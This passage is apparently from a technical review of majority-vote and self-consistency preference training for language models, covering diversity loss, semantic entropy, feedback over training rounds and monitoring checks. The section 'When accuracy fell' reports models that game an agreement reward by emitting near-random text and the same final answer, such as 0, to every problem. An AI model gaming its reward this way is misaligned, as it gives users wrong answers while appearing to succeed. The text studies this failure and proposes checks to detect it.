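The Qwen results show that post-training can remove a great deal of diversity, but Qwen's developers have not released the intermediate version needed to tell which stage is responsible. Cluster counts for the other models are weak evidence that DPO reduces diversity. For Mistral, DPO raised the number of single-cluster questions from 3 to 8 out of 200, but it removed no more clusters on average than supervised fine-tuning had. For Llama, the average number of clusters rose slightly in the final stage. Token entropy gives better evidence. In the Mistral models, it fell from 1.18 to 1.06 nats after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.78 after DPO. DPO can evidently narrow a model's responses, but how much depends on the training recipe.

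*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell) also found that samples became less varied after DPO, and that 30% to 40% of samples on difficult mathematics problems were duplicates.

#### Restoring the signal

Raising the sampling temperature helps only a little. In Liu's test with five samples per question, raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions whose samples all fell into one cluster from 62% to 38%. A higher temperature can also make responses incoherent. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO-trained model sampled at a temperature of 1.4 was asked for a two-sentence story. It began coherently, then produced fragments of code and random words.

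Another option is to train the model to vary its answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) observed that when Llama-3-8B gave a wrong answer on SQuAD, all ten samples were identical about 12% of the time. They then tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from several wordings of the right answer to each question. In DPO, the chosen response was a list of varied wordings and the rejected response was a list of near-identical ones. Both methods teach the model to vary its wording rather than its meaning. The hope is that the model will still keep to one meaning when it knows the answer, but will vary its meaning when it does not.

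The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three models and three sets of questions, and the average accuracy of the same models on TriviaQA.

| Fine-tuning | AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 64.8% |
| Supervised, one answer per question | 0.736 | 55.2% |
| Supervised, varied answers | 0.749 | 58.5% |
| DPO, varied lists | 0.746 | 65.8% |
| Supervised with varied answers, then DPO | 0.761 | 58.4% |

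About half of the largest gain also appears with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so variety is not the only cause. The DPO version looks most useful because it improved error detection without reducing accuracy. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues set the detection threshold to accept 80% of correct answers. At that threshold, supervised training with varied answers reduced the share of errors that went undetected from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

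Li and colleagues report that semantic entropy from a fine-tuned model also predicts errors in the original model's responses. A developer could therefore measure uncertainty with a fine-tuned copy and still sample the responses for the pairs from the unchanged policy. Li and colleagues tested only short factual answers, so the method may not work as well on longer ones.

### Feedback over training rounds

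Prasad and colleagues found that the vote share of the most common answer rose with every round of ScPO on all three of their datasets. They suggest three causes: the policy becomes more accurate, preference training reduces variety, and the policy learns to give the winning answer in a single response. Only the first makes a high vote share better evidence of correctness. Because vote shares rise, a fixed threshold becomes a weaker filter with each round. Prasad and colleagues raised theirs in the second round from 50% of the votes to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH.

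*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives how the vote share changes when training rewards the majority answer and penalises distance from the policy at the start of the round. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for that round gives the answer the probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

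Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. If $\beta = 1$ and the policy starts with a slight preference for a wrong answer, each round multiplies the odds of that wrong answer by $e \approx 2.7$.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Another wrong answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.08 |
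| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.30 |

At the start, the high entropy would mark this prompt as worth labelling, and a threshold of half the votes would probably drop it. After two rounds, the wrong answer easily passes the threshold and the prompt no longer looks uncertain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that rewarding the majority drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1.

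The calculation exaggerates the danger because real training moves only part of the way to the best policy in each step. The proof also assumes that the majority answer never changes, but Wilson and colleagues found that training on other prompts can correct it. The calculation still applies to prompts that a threshold would have excluded, if the developer trains on all prompts or if training on other prompts raises the policy's agreement on them. ScPO, like the proof, measures each round's change from the policy at the start of that round, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its original answers.

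#### When accuracy fell

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued this feedback for hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. At each step the model produced 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on three other sets of problems at first rose as fast as it did when the reward was based on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, about half a pass through the data, and then collapsed, while training with true answers continued to improve the model.

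The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science problems. The model's reasoning reached the correct results for a problem about preparing a sucrose solution (68.4 grams) and another about the maximum speed of a wheel ($\tau_0/k$), but its final answer to both was 0, which earned the full reward.

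Better settings delay the collapse but don't prevent it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five rewards based on agreement among a model's own samples or on its confidence, and varies the temperature, batch size, distance penalty and number of samples. Accuracy eventually declined at nearly all settings. Even with the most stable combination, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

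ScPO is much less exposed to this feedback than the reinforcement learning runs, which took new votes at every step. ScPO takes new votes only once per round, and Prasad and colleagues stopped after two rounds. Running DPO in many short rounds would fall between the two.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They held out 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was then close to its best.
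- They took all the votes from the starting model and never updated them. Training remained stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained on the third of the problems where the most common answer had the most votes. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through this subset.

Wilson and colleagues report that fixed votes, taken from their starting model, were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy but produced much less of the update that true answers would give. The third remedy resembles ScPO's threshold and depends on the model having few shared errors among its most confident answers.

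### Legitimate disagreement

Some prompts have several good answers, so variety among the responses is not a sign of error. If six of eight drafts of a wedding toast are sentimental and two are funny, the funny ones are not mistakes. But a rule that marks the most common kind of response as chosen teaches the model to stop writing them.

Choosing responses by majority vote can also teach a model not to ask for clarification. Suppose a user asks when the next election is without naming a country. Seven of eight responses might assume the United States, and one might ask which country the user means. The question may be the best response, but the vote would reject it because it is the rarest.

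Preference training narrows a model's responses even when the labels represent everyone's views. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a population in which 80% prefer one response and 20% prefer another. The policy that standard training aims for gives the majority's response 99.99991% of the time. With DPO, the best margin for such a pair is only $\log 4$, but the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the two responses, so the odds change by a factor of

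$$4^{1/\beta}$$

which is about a million when $\beta = 0.1$. Labels from a vote are more extreme, because they always favour the commoner response and leave out the 20% entirely. The DPO loss then has no minimum, so the policy keeps moving towards that response for as long as training continues.

Slocum and colleagues propose separating two things that $\beta$ normally controls together. Their objective rewards the entropy of the policy with strength $\alpha$, and uses $\beta$ only to keep the policy close to the reference model. The best policy is

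$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Standard training corresponds to $\alpha = \beta$. If $\alpha = 1$, the reference model favours neither response, and the rewards differ by $\log 4$, the policy keeps the 80–20 split. In the reported experiments, this objective gave a better combination of quality and variety than DPO with adjusted sampling settings. However, it cannot recover a division that a vote has already removed from the labels.

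Questions with several valid answers are also a problem for rules that request a label when samples disagree. Li and colleagues found that NQ-Open contains some of these questions, and that semantic entropy puts their valid answers in separate clusters. The model then looks uncertain although all its answers are right. A rule that ranks prompts by semantic entropy would select these questions for labeling, and the judge would have to choose between two correct answers.

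Supporters of voting can reply that it was never meant for such prompts, and that a developer can sort a mixed collection first. The developer could use voting for prompts with one checkable answer, semantic clusters for factual prompts without a fixed format, and random pairs labelled by several judges for prompts about values or taste. This reply answers most of the objection for mathematics, but it is less convincing for methods such as *Semantic Voting*, which apply the same principle to open-ended text, where several good responses are normal.

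The spread of the samples is not enough to sort prompts, because ignorance and legitimate variety can produce the same spread. A judge could instead compare two differing responses and decide whether both could be acceptable. Some prompts will still be hard to classify. For example, a request for advice on a medical treatment may combine a factual question with a choice that depends on the patient's values, and a vote among samples is appropriate only for the factual part.

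### Checks to run

A developer can detect most of these failures by setting aside a few hundred prompts before training and sampling responses to them after every round. The temperature, number of samples and clustering code should stay the same, because changing any of them changes the measured agreement.

| Check | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by vote share | High-agreement answers are often wrong | Use true answers or a judge for those prompts |
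| Share of prompts with one cluster | It rises from round to round without a gain in accuracy | Stop, or measure uncertainty with another model |
| Response length | Responses become much shorter, longer or more repetitive | Inspect samples and the chosen and rejected responses |
| Accuracy on separate benchmarks | It falls while agreement or reward rises | Return to an earlier checkpoint |

The first check needs only a small set of prompts with known answers. With 50 labelled prompts in each of three vote-share bands, the standard error of each band's accuracy is at most 7 points, small enough to distinguish a band that is 80% accurate from one that is 50% accurate. Shafayat and colleagues used a similarly small set, about 170 problems (1% of DAPO), to decide when to stop. For prompts without known answers, a judge can compare the chosen and rejected responses without seeing which is which.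 If it agrees with the rule's labels only half the time in some band, those labels are probably no better than random.

The same labelled prompts show whether agreement is growing faster than accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' run with majority labels, the average share of responses that matched the majority exceeded accuracy by 9 points at the start and by 15 points after 20 steps. In their run with true answers, the difference stayed between 9 and 10 points.

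Clustering requires no labels. Liu advises against relying on measures of spread when all ten samples fall into one cluster on more than 5% of prompts. That share varies so much with the clustering method that a change between rounds is more informative than any fixed limit. Counting how often the same final answer appears on unrelated prompts is also useful, and would have exposed the model that answered 0 to everything.

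Length can reveal other kinds of collapse. In the comparison of five rewards, rewarding the probability of a response made responses shorter, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Length is also a useful baseline for an uncertainty measure. On GSM8K, Liu found that response length alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.849, versus 0.724 for token entropy, and that adding entropy to length barely improved detection. A developer who finds the same could rank prompts by response length without computing the other measure.

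Benchmark accuracy should be measured on tasks outside the training data, with a grader that was not used to label the pairs. Otherwise the score can keep rising while the policy gets worse, as it did in the random-selection run that ended in empty responses. One benchmark that takes little compute may be enough to decide when to stop training, since accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked at about the same step on every test set.
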